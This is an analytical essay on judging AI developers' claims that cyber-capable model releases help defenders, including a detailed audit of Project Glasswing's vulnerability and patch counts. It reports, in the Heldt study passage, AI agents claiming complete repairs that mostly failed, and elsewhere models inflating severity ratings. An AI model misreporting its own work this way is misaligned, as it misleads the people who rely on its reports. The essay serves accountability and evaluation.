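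A developer's estimate of how much risk its model adds depends on the baseline. It can compare the model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already on the market, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. The second baseline allows total risk to grow through a series of small increases. If ten releases each make attackers 5% more successful than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet attackers end up 63% more successful than at the start.

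Even a correct comparison with a rival's model doesn't prove that release is harmless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions under which a developer could weaken its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. In the invented example, a further 12.5% rise in attackers' success from using both models would cancel the whole improvement from 117 to 104.

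A developer rarely knows exactly how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival's safeguards work, and it has a motive to guess in its own favor. In GovAI's view, if Anthropic had kept its old pause commitment and relied on the exception for competitors' behavior, it would have had an incentive to argue that the added risk was small "even when it wasn't".

A deeper objection is that every developer can use marginal reasoning to excuse itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk from competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Commenters on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed a case with three developers and an independent 80% chance for each. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%,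 so each could say that it adds about three percentage points. One commenter replied that people join AI companies because they expect to improve the odds of a good future, not because of this reasoning. The commenter may be right, but those people would then have to show the improvement, since a small marginal risk isn't evidence of it.

It also matters whether the rival's model exists yet. Anthropic was only predicting a rival model when it announced Glasswing. With the invented numbers, immediate general release is better over a year than no release only if the rival's model arrives within about nine months. But restricting access until that model arrives, then releasing generally, is better than either. A forecast that attackers will catch up is therefore a better reason to give defenders early access than to give everyone access now.

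If the rival's model is already out, general release still has to leave less harm than restricted access would in that same situation. Suppose restricted access would raise the share of harm that defenders remove from 10% to 17%. Harm under restricted access would then be about 108, and the advantage of general release would shrink from 13 units to 4.

### Setting other benefits against the risk

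A developer that never counts benefits overlooks what people lose when it withholds a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision alone, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risk or account for the losses from keeping a model closed. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing knowledge of virology from a model, which might stop a bioterrorist but could also hinder students and scientists who work on diseases.

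The assumed size of the benefits can even determine which release policy comes out best. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 31.5% of cases where the assumed benefits of wider release were in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 6.5% where they were in the highest quarter. These percentages aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms rather than estimating them from data. But they show how easily a developer could get the answer it wants by assuming large benefits.

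To argue well that benefits offset risk, a developer has to state how large the remaining risk is, what the benefits are, who receives them and why they require this form of release. If a restricted model could provide the same medical benefits, those benefits don't justify general release. The developer also has to defend how it weighs, say, a year of faster research against a higher chance of an attack on a power grid. People can reasonably disagree about that, especially where the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who never used the model.

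The developer's own interests are a further problem. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, while open release can help a company set a technical standard and leave others to bear the harm from misuse. Revenue benefits the company, so it should not count as a benefit to society unless the company shows how the money helps other people. Williams and colleagues also say that if one developer accepts weaker safeguards because of a model's benefits, competitors that measure themselves against it may weaken theirs as well.

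### How to spot a slide between the arguments

Developers often use both arguments in the same text. In the Glasswing post, Anthropic wrote that the abilities that make models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws, which is hardening. Further down, it said it eventually wanted wide access "for cybersecurity purposes, but also for the myriad other benefits". The second half of that phrase is an offset argument. Anthropic made wider release depend on better safeguards, so it did not claim that the benefits were enough. But readers who have just learned about the repair of a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD may also become more confident in the other benefits, though the post gives no comparable evidence for them.

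A developer that writes "reduces", "prevents" or "secures" is usually claiming that the risk is lower, while one that writes "outweighs" or "justifies" is usually accepting the risk and citing a separate benefit. If the wording is vague, readers can consider whether doubling the benefit would lower the risk. If installing twice as many patches would mean fewer successful attacks, the patches belong in the risk estimate. Doubling the number of discounts for charities wouldn't change the number of attacks, so the discounts count as a benefit that offsets the risk.

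Both arguments can be sound in the same decision if the developer counts each benefit only once. In the invented example, general release would add 30 units of harm without defenders' efforts, but defenders prevent 26, leaving a net increase of 4. A developer would count the 26 units twice if it reported the net increase of 4 and then argued that the 26 units of prevented harm outweigh it.

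## Grading the evidence by what an outsider can check

A developer who says that a release lowers risk has to show what defenders did with the model, and most of the facts about that are in the developer's own files. Outsiders can check some kinds of evidence much better than others. From weakest to strongest, these are:

1. a bare assertion
2. a testimonial from a partner or customer
3. the developer's own count
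4. a count with a sample that third parties have checked
5. public artifacts, such as vulnerability records and code changes that maintainers have merged
6. a measured outcome with a comparison, such as faster patching than in a control group

The scale ranks how well people outside the company can check a claim. A claim with a low grade may still be true, because a developer can know that its model stopped an attack without being able to prove it. Readers have to grade each claim separately, since claims in the same document can have different grades. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the August launch post for GPT-5.6-Cyber, contains claims at four different grades.

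### Assertions and testimonials

OpenAI wrote in that post that wide access to frontier AI for defenders is "crucial to accelerating and automating cyber defense". Nobody can check or disprove this claim, so it is evidence of little more than what OpenAI believes or wants readers to believe.

An assertion is more useful if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. In August Anthropic wrote that Project Glasswing "gave defenders a window of time" to find and fix vulnerabilities. A reader can search the post and the pages it links to for when that window began and ended, and what people fixed during it. Any such facts deserve their own grade. Without them, the sentence shouldn't change anyone's mind, however good the evidence in the next paragraph is.

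A testimonial at least comes from someone who has used the model. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's post that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished tasks "in under a day" that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks. This is a specific comparison from a named source, but OpenAI chose whom to quote, so readers can't tell whether his experience is typical.

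An outsider can check a testimonial by looking for the partner's own account of the work and finding out whether the partner sells products built on the model. It also helps to check whether the testimonial describes work already done or work still planned. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it published statements from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. None of the statements includes a figure, and Intel's representative wrote only that the company "looks forward to partnering with OpenAI".

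Some testimonials look like measurements. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare's team considered Mythos Preview's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gave neither rate.

### The developer's own count

OpenAI's August post also lists "over 400 vulnerabilities" in "a popular operating system kernel", the core of a system such as Windows or Linux. The figure suggests that the model can produce many findings, but the post doesn't name the kernel, so outsiders can't look for the fixes. OpenAI said it was working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and repair the flaws.

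An outsider who can't check a count can still ask what it counts:

- Are these crashes, suspected flaws, confirmed flaws or repaired ones?
- Who decided how severe they are?
- How much code did the developer search, and for how long?
- How many findings turned out to be false, already known or duplicates?

A number's meaning depends on what the developer counted. The glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has reviewed it. Even a careful developer can count duplicates. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after it discovered that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated others on its own list.

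Counts are also a poor way to compare models. *FrontierCyber*, from the security testing company Irregular, points out that discoveries in real software depend on the choice of system, timing, tools, the operator's setup and luck. A developer that doubles its count may have a better model, or it may have searched twice as much code.

### A count with a checked sample

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) reports "94.2% true positives" among the findings that outside security firms had reviewed by November 2. This is much stronger evidence than an unchecked count, because the firms reproduced each issue and judged whether it was real. It shows that the model was usually right about the flaws in the reviewed sample.

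The rate may not hold for the remaining findings because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to the firms first, so the sample isn't random. Suppose a model produces 1,000 findings, and reviewers check the 200 that look most serious and confirm 180, or 90%. If only half of the other 800 are real, the total is 580 real flaws, not the 900 that a 90% rate would imply. If the reviewers had drawn the 200 at random and confirmed 180, the true rate would probably lie between about 86% and 94%.

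Anthropic's rate counts a flaw as "true" even if someone had already reported it or maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic explains this on the dashboard and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

An outsider should also ask who the reviewers are, who chose them and whether they may publish a disagreement. Anthropic lists the firms on its website, so an outsider could ask them. Unnamed reviewers are harder to question. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, a post about flaws its models found in encryption methods, says only that the company consulted "academics" to confirm the findings. The anonymity did little harm here because Anthropic published full papers on the two main findings, which any cryptographer can check.

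### Public records and merged code

The fourth grade in OpenAI's post is a public record: "Google fixed the vulnerability, assigning it as CVE-2026-15903." CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog that gives known flaws a number. This one was in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. To check such a claim, an outsider can:

1. look up the number and compare the product, severity and date with the developer's description
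2. see whom the record or the vendor's security notice credits with the discovery
3. find the code change in the project's repository, and see whether the maintainers rewrote it or later removed it
4. find the first release that contains the fix

These steps can show that the flaw was real and that somebody repaired it, but not that attackers would have found it, that an older tool would have missed it, or that users have installed the fix.

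A developer can mislead readers by putting one claim backed by a solid record next to many that have none. CVE-2026-15903 is good evidence for one flaw in V8, but not for the 400 claimed in the kernel. Similarly, if a developer reports a number of merged fixes without listing them, readers have only the developer's own count. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported 72 fixes to open-source projects but didn't link the figure to the individual code changes.

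Counting records can inflate a total too, because one flaw may have both a CVE number and a separate advisory on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. Anthropic's dashboard lists two CVE numbers for the same finding in the operating system FreeBSD. A count of records can also understate the work, because some maintainers publish a fix without an advisory.

A merged fix may also be incomplete. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents repair vulnerable software and then tried further attacks. The original exploit no longer worked in 524 tests, but a different exploit worked in 92 of them. Some tests were on unfinished repairs, so the share may be different for final patches. A reader can look for later CVE records about the same code to see whether a fix held.

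### Outcomes with a comparison

The best evidence would compare a measured outcome, such as the number of break-ins or the time taken to install patches, between defenders who have the model and similar defenders who don't. Suppose 200 qualified organizations apply for a restricted model and the developer can admit only 100 at first. If it chooses them by lottery, it can later compare how long each group took to patch discovered flaws and how many attacks succeeded. The lottery matters because organizations picked for their strong security teams would probably patch faster even without the model.

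No developer appears to have published a result like this. The closest is in Anthropic's May update on Glasswing, which says Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, "over ten times more" than Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148. This result has a named partner, a count of repaired flaws and a comparison with an older model. But the two searches covered different versions of the browser, and Anthropic didn't report whether Mozilla put the same effort into both. The count also doesn't show how many attacks on Firefox users the repairs prevented.

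Two other results in the update show why a control group is needed. Customers of Anthropic's code scanner patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, much faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Hardly any other developer claims include prevented harm, but readers don't know whether the bank's existing checks would have caught the transfer.

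An outsider assessing an outcome claim should ask how the developer selected the two groups it compared, whether it chose the measure before seeing the results, and what else changed in the meantime. Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, included over five times as many patches as usual in one release. The increase could mean that its customers are safer, or that everyone now knows about many more vulnerabilities in its products.

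### Why developers mostly report activity

Developers have good practical reasons for publishing so few outcomes. A company can count flaws, accounts and credits in its own database on the day of a launch. Outcomes take months to emerge, depend on what maintainers and users do, and include attacks that never happened, which leave no trace.

Activity figures also nearly always go up, which makes them useful in a launch post. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits for work on open-source security and reported $4 million in earlier donations. These amounts show that it was willing to pay for defense, but not what was fixed as a result, which it was too early to know in the case of the credits.

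Reporting flaws faster can even make things worse for a while. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed time to write patches. A developer that ignored such requests would have had a higher count of reported flaws, but also a longer queue of unpatched ones.

### What defensive tests measure

Controlled tests could supply part of the missing comparison, but the tests in system cards mostly measure offense. All four cyber capability tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measure how well the model finds or exploits flaws. In one, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit for Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts.

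The card also has a test of "secure and defensive coding", which measures how often each model's safeguards would block defensive work. Anthropic took a sample of real cybersecurity traffic and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic called this "a critical advantage to defenders", but the test doesn't measure whether the sessions that got through led to better code.

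OpenAI's August post similarly reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests in a test of advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures how often the models answer instead of refusing. The requests include writing chains of exploits and bypassing logins, so the answers would also be useful to attackers.

System cards understandably concentrate on offense, because developers write them to assess danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a model the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, partly because the model could turn known flaws into exploits. Irregular, an outside tester, also examined offense. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As a result, readers know much more about how much a new model could help attackers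 than about how much harm defenders could prevent with it.

Independent researchers have begun to test AI attack and repair on the same flaws. Heldt and colleagues gave AI agents 209 publicly known memory flaws, once to attack and once to repair. An attack succeeded if it triggered the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the patched program still compiled and the attack no longer worked.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
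|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex seems to favor defense only because it was much worse than GPT-5.5 at attacking. It repaired slightly fewer flaws than GPT-5.5, and its own lead in repairs over attacks was too small to rule out chance.

Because models may have seen solutions to publicly known flaws during training, Heldt and colleagues also used five software environments with no published solutions. In these, a repair had to stop the attack and keep the program working. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. When an attacker and a defender took turns and the attacker could read the defender's patch, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. Some of those wins came from patches that broke the program, and the rounds weren't independent.

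The agents' own reports were unreliable. In the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases, and 9 of those repairs didn't earn full marks. So a developer that counts patches should explain whether anyone other than the model tested them. Heldt and colleagues measured agents working alone on software that the researchers knew well, and the results may not carry over to human security teams that use a model as a tool.

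Scoring rules can decide whether attackers or defenders win. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI agents and EU security law, cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities while attacking agents gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases. It reports that the difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. When a model is said to "favor defense," it helps to check whether its patches had to leave the software usable.

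Other tests cover work that patch counts leave out. *SecRespond* (2026) tests what agents can do after a break-in, such as reconstructing the attacker's path and identifying the address the attack came from. The AI company Turing (2026) released CyberStrike, which has 120 defensive tasks, 68 offensive ones and 12 on investigating incidents. These tests are useful, but the review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) found in July that research had not yet shown defensive systems keeping pace with autonomous attacks under comparable conditions.

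### What developers can publish without helping attackers

Coordinated disclosure is a good reason for developers to withhold details of unpatched flaws. Finders usually wait 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Glasswing as in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged.

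Partners may want secrecy too. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Glasswing partners initially asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so they could share important findings. Researchers also have reason to keep test problems private, because future models could learn the answers.

But disclosure periods end, and under the usual convention, details of a flaw found on April 7 should be public by about August 20 at the latest. Some information also never helps attackers, such as how a count is defined, how a sample is drawn or what share of reports proved false. Heldt and colleagues published anonymous results for each test and the code for their calculations but withheld the vulnerable software, exploits and patches, so others can recompute their tables without learning how to attack anything.

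For individual flaws, a developer can publish hashes, as Anthropic does on its dashboard. Anthropic writes a structured file with the project, the flaw's location, severity ratings, a description and steps to reproduce the flaw, then computes the file's 128-character hash. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash, which will be different if even one character has changed.

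A matching hash proves that the file is the one Anthropic committed to, but the flaw the file describes could still be trivial or nonexistent. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared online. An outsider therefore needs an archived copy of the page to confirm the date.

The list is useful mainly because Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If Anthropic published only its successes, readers could still count the withdrawn and unrevealed entries. Anthropic also dates its updates and explains corrections, so outsiders know why the November totals fell.

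Anthropic could also use the same records to publish the median time from report to patch for each level of severity, and compare it with the time the same maintainers took to fix flaws that other people reported in those months. This would show whether maintainers fix flaws from AI-generated reports faster or slower than others, though it wouldn't be a controlled experiment. Attackers would learn nothing about any particular flaw.

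## Worked example: the vulnerability counts from Project Glasswing

On May 22, 2026, six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic published the project's first results. The headline number was more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The post described Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects and, separately, the work of about 50 partners on their own software. It gave a count for each stage only for the open-source scan.

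### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

| Stage of the open-source scan | Number | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | The model |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, or Anthropic in a few cases |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | The same reviewers |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
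| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 | Maintainers, the firms or the model |
| Patched | 75 | Maintainers |

The main percentages follow from these numbers:

- 1,587 ÷ 1,752 = 90.6% of the checked findings were real.
- 1,094 ÷ 1,752 = 62.4% were real and as severe as the model had rated them.
- 62.4% of 6,202 is about 3,870, which Anthropic gave as "nearly 3,900" severe flaws that the scan was on track to produce.
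- 75 ÷ 530 = 14% of the severe flaws reported to maintainers had a patch.
- 75 ÷ 3,870 = about 2% of the projected severe flaws had a patch.

The 14% measures maintainers' progress on the flaws they knew about, while the 2% measures the progress of the whole effort. Maintainers weren't responsible for most of the gap, because they couldn't fix flaws that hadn't been reported to them. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed severe flaws waiting to be reported.

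The 90.6% figure makes the model look more accurate about severity than it was. Reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings they checked and downgraded another 493, so they disagreed with more than a third of the high and critical ratings.

The figure of 530 also includes 175 findings that only the model had rated as high or critical. They were among 1,129 findings that Anthropic passed on without checking, at maintainers' request. Excluding those 175 leaves about 355 severe flaws that were checked before being reported.

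### Whether the projection holds

Reviewers had checked 28% of the 6,202 findings. If those findings were a random sample, the projection would be quite precise, with a likely range of about 3,750 to 4,000. But Anthropic didn't explain in the post how it chose the sample. It usually sends the most severe findings to reviewers first. Everything in this group had a high or critical rating, but reviewers may have started with the critical findings, or with those that were easiest to reproduce.

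The effect of a biased sample is easy to work out, because 1,094 severe flaws are confirmed whatever happens to the other 4,450 findings.

| Share of the unchecked findings that prove severe | Total severe flaws |
|---|---|
| 62.4%, as in the sample | About 3,870 |
| 40% | About 2,870 |
| 20% | About 1,980 |

Later reviews are mildly reassuring about whether the findings were real. By August 26, the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings of all severities and confirmed 4,576 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). That is 91.4%, so the confirmation rate did not drop as reviewers worked through the list. These totals don't show whether the severity ratings were equally reliable.

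By November 2 the rate had reached 94.2%. Since August, the number of reviewed findings had risen by 1,368, but the number of confirmed findings had risen by 1,433. New reviews can't confirm more findings than they cover, so Anthropic must have reclassified older findings or changed which ones it counted.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for the projection. In November, Anthropic marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger of findings, or 23%, as duplicates of its other findings. If the same share of the projected flaws were duplicates, about 3,000 distinct ones would remain. The real share could be quite different, since many of the duplicates may have been among the findings nobody had reviewed.

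### The partners' ten thousand

Anthropic didn't publish a comparable breakdown of the partners' total. It didn't report how many candidates the partners started with, who rated the severity, how many findings an outsider had checked or how many the partners had repaired. The total averages roughly 200 severe flaws per partner, which fits Anthropic's statement that most had found hundreds.

Some news coverage mixed up the two efforts. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in 1,000 open-source projects, with only 97 patched. The 10,000 came from the partners, while the 97 patches, which cover all severities, came from the open-source scan. Dividing 97 by 10,000 gives a patch rate of about 1%, which describes neither effort. The partners may well have patched far more,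 since they were mostly repairing their own code.

In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from open-source scanning between April and October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of these as high or critical, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The new total can't be compared directly with the ten thousand in May, because it includes all severities and Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in June.

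Only some of the partners answered the survey behind the October figures, so Anthropic called the number an undercount and expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That would mean at least 165,000 severe flaws. But partners that found many flaws may have been more willing to answer, in which case multiplying their results would overstate the total.

### The named results

An outsider can do more with a result that has a name attached. Anthropic named three in May:

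- Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.
- Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.
- The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity.

The wolfSSL flaw, CVE-2026-5194, is the best publicly documented. Anthropic lists it as critical on its disclosure dashboard, alongside 12 other CVE records for the same library. A forged certificate would have worked only against devices that relied on the vulnerable code.

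Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code and a security notice for each version, so a reader can look for the 271 fixes in them. The number of CVE records will probably be lower, because Mozilla often groups many memory errors under one record. Cloudflare's result is harder to check, since a company can repair systems on its own servers without publishing anything. Until someone checks the numbers against the organizations' own records, both are claims that Anthropic passed on.

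The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, have published their own assessment of Anthropic's reports. In May, lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg said that hours of review had reduced five "confirmed" Mythos findings to one low-severity vulnerability (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a maintainer may not count a finding labelled "confirmed" as a vulnerability.

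### Schneier's criticism and Anthropic's explanations

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries reported in the May update but objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He found "something fishy about the data" and called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust.

Schneier was right about the patches, whether one uses the 14% or the 2%. He didn't say what seemed wrong with the data, but at least one set of numbers doesn't add up. Anthropic had reported about 355 checked severe flaws and had 827 more waiting, a total of about 1,182, but its reviewers had confirmed only 1,094. Anthropic didn't explain the difference, but its reviewers may have raised the severity of some findings that the model had rated lower, which the 1,094 would leave out.

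His complaint about secrecy is stronger for the partners' results than for the open-source scan. Anthropic had opened the dashboard with the May update. Coordinated disclosure justifies withholding the details of unpatched flaws, but not totals for the partners, such as how many flaws they had repaired.

Anthropic had already given three explanations for the low number of patches in the update itself.

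In May, it was fair to say that it was too early for many patches, because most of the usual 90-day disclosure period was still left. Anthropic also predicted that many more would follow soon.

Anthropic probably missed some patches, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the change by scanning the code with Claude. An outsider can't tell how many patches it missed.

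Maintainers were already overloaded with AI-generated reports, and Anthropic acknowledged that even its fairly slow pace was adding to their burden. Accepting this explanation, unlike the other two, means accepting most of Schneier's point.

Anthropic also wrote that a severe flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, but it didn't say which flaws the average covered. If it included only the 75 with a patch, it left out 455 that were still open, some of which would take much longer. The average would then reflect the fastest repairs and understate how long a typical flaw stays dangerous.

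### Where patching stood in November

The table compares the dashboard's first version with its November 2, 2026 update. It covers flaws of all severities, so its May numbers are higher than those for severe flaws alone.

| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
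| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had patched more than six times as many flaws as in May, and the share of reported flaws that were patched had doubled. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers had acknowledged only 71% of the reports, down from 91%, which fits Anthropic's explanation that they were overloaded.

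The 12% is low partly because many of the reports were new in November. A fairer test uses only the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, for which the 90-day window had ended by August 20. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. That upper limit could be somewhat higher, since Anthropic has removed duplicates from its totals and probably still misses some patches. Still, the 90-day window doesn't explain most of the gap that Schneier noticed.

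Some of the reported flaws may also never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them, and warns that they may include false positives. Other reports describe real bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix. Anthropic also notes that users may not have installed the fixes for the 629 patched flaws.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that has reported 120 findings in 15 open-source projects, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this rate to the checks his team carries out before anyone else sees a report. These are his own figures for his own project, but they suggest that a low patch rate is not inevitable when AI finds the flaws.

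### Why critics count 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a lower count, 217 fixes, and called the result "a staggering failure". Infosecurity Magazine repeated the number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

Both numbers come from Anthropic. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 are all reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released patch. The ledger may lag behind, because Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only when its disclosure period ends. The 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched, but the number an outsider can confirm entry by entry is closer to 217.

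VulnCheck points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. Those 15 are status changes in the ledger, so they don't show that maintainers released only 15 patches in those two months.

VulnCheck also misread the duplicates, taking their sudden increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that is the same bug as another of its own findings. If someone else already knew about the flaw, the finding is listed as "withdrawn", and only 419 entries were withdrawn, some of them for other reasons.

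The reports still create extra work for maintainers. Anthropic said in early October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them. A month later, its count of direct reports was 3,225, after it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had probably read many reports about flaws they already knew about.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the debate, but it has also done useful independent work. It searched public records and found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published so far in 2026. It knew of attacks using two of them. VulnCheck considers this evidence that the danger was overstated. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders patched the flaws in time, so the low number alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

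### What happens when maintainers do the checking

Anthropic's main response to the backlog was a new opt-in service, OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers reports straight from the model without first passing them through Anthropic's reviewers. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000.

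curl joined at the end of October and received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. The model had rated one as medium and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers concluded:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

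The wrong report had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability that it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standard. Much of the difference between that 11% and the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard therefore comes from what people count as a vulnerability. Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and curl had recently become stricter about what deserves a low severity rating. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought bugs were labeled as vulnerabilities much too readily.

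Even good reports took a lot of work, because most of the suggested patches weren't usable and the maintainers had to work through long descriptions and write their own patches. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

Curl is one well-tested project, and its batch was mostly low-severity reports, so the 11% shouldn't be applied to the findings that outside firms had reviewed. But other projects have received inflated severity ratings too. Cornelißen cites an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He also reports that Anthropic has acknowledged complaints about this from some maintainers. Inflated ratings make triage harder, because a maintainer with 40 reports marked "high" can't tell which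 one to open first.

### What other tools would have found

None of these counts measures the benefit of giving defenders Mythos Preview. Measuring it would require running an older model and conventional tools on the same 1,000 projects, with the same budget, and comparing the flaws that reviewers confirmed. Anthropic has not published such a test, but there is some indirect evidence.

Older models were already finding many vulnerabilities. According to TechInformed, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 in open-source software. Anthropic wrote in its May update that many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Its Firefox comparison, though loose, implies that Mozilla had found at most 27 flaws with Opus 4.6.

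The dashboard makes Mythos Preview's contribution even harder to isolate. It includes findings by other Claude models, and its records start on November 1, 2025, more than three months before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Some of the 629 patches may therefore fix vulnerabilities found without Mythos Preview.

The main conventional tool is a fuzzer, which feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records that Anthropic had listed by November involve memory errors, which fuzzers are built to find. More fuzzing might have found some of them eventually, though a fuzzer can also run a faulty line millions of times and miss the problem, as happened with the old FFmpeg flaw. Fuzzers are much less suited to most of the remaining flaws, such as bypassed logins. In the wolfSSL case, the software accepts a forged certificate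 and carries on normally, so there is no crash to detect.

Schneier went further and wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He gave no data in the post, and one commenter pointed out that nobody could make that claim without the evidence Anthropic was withholding. Anthropic's evidence doesn't settle the question either. It cited two academic benchmarks that it had helped to support, and the security testing company XBOW, which called Mythos Preview a significant step up on its test of web exploits. These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, and a model can be far better at that without finding many more of them.

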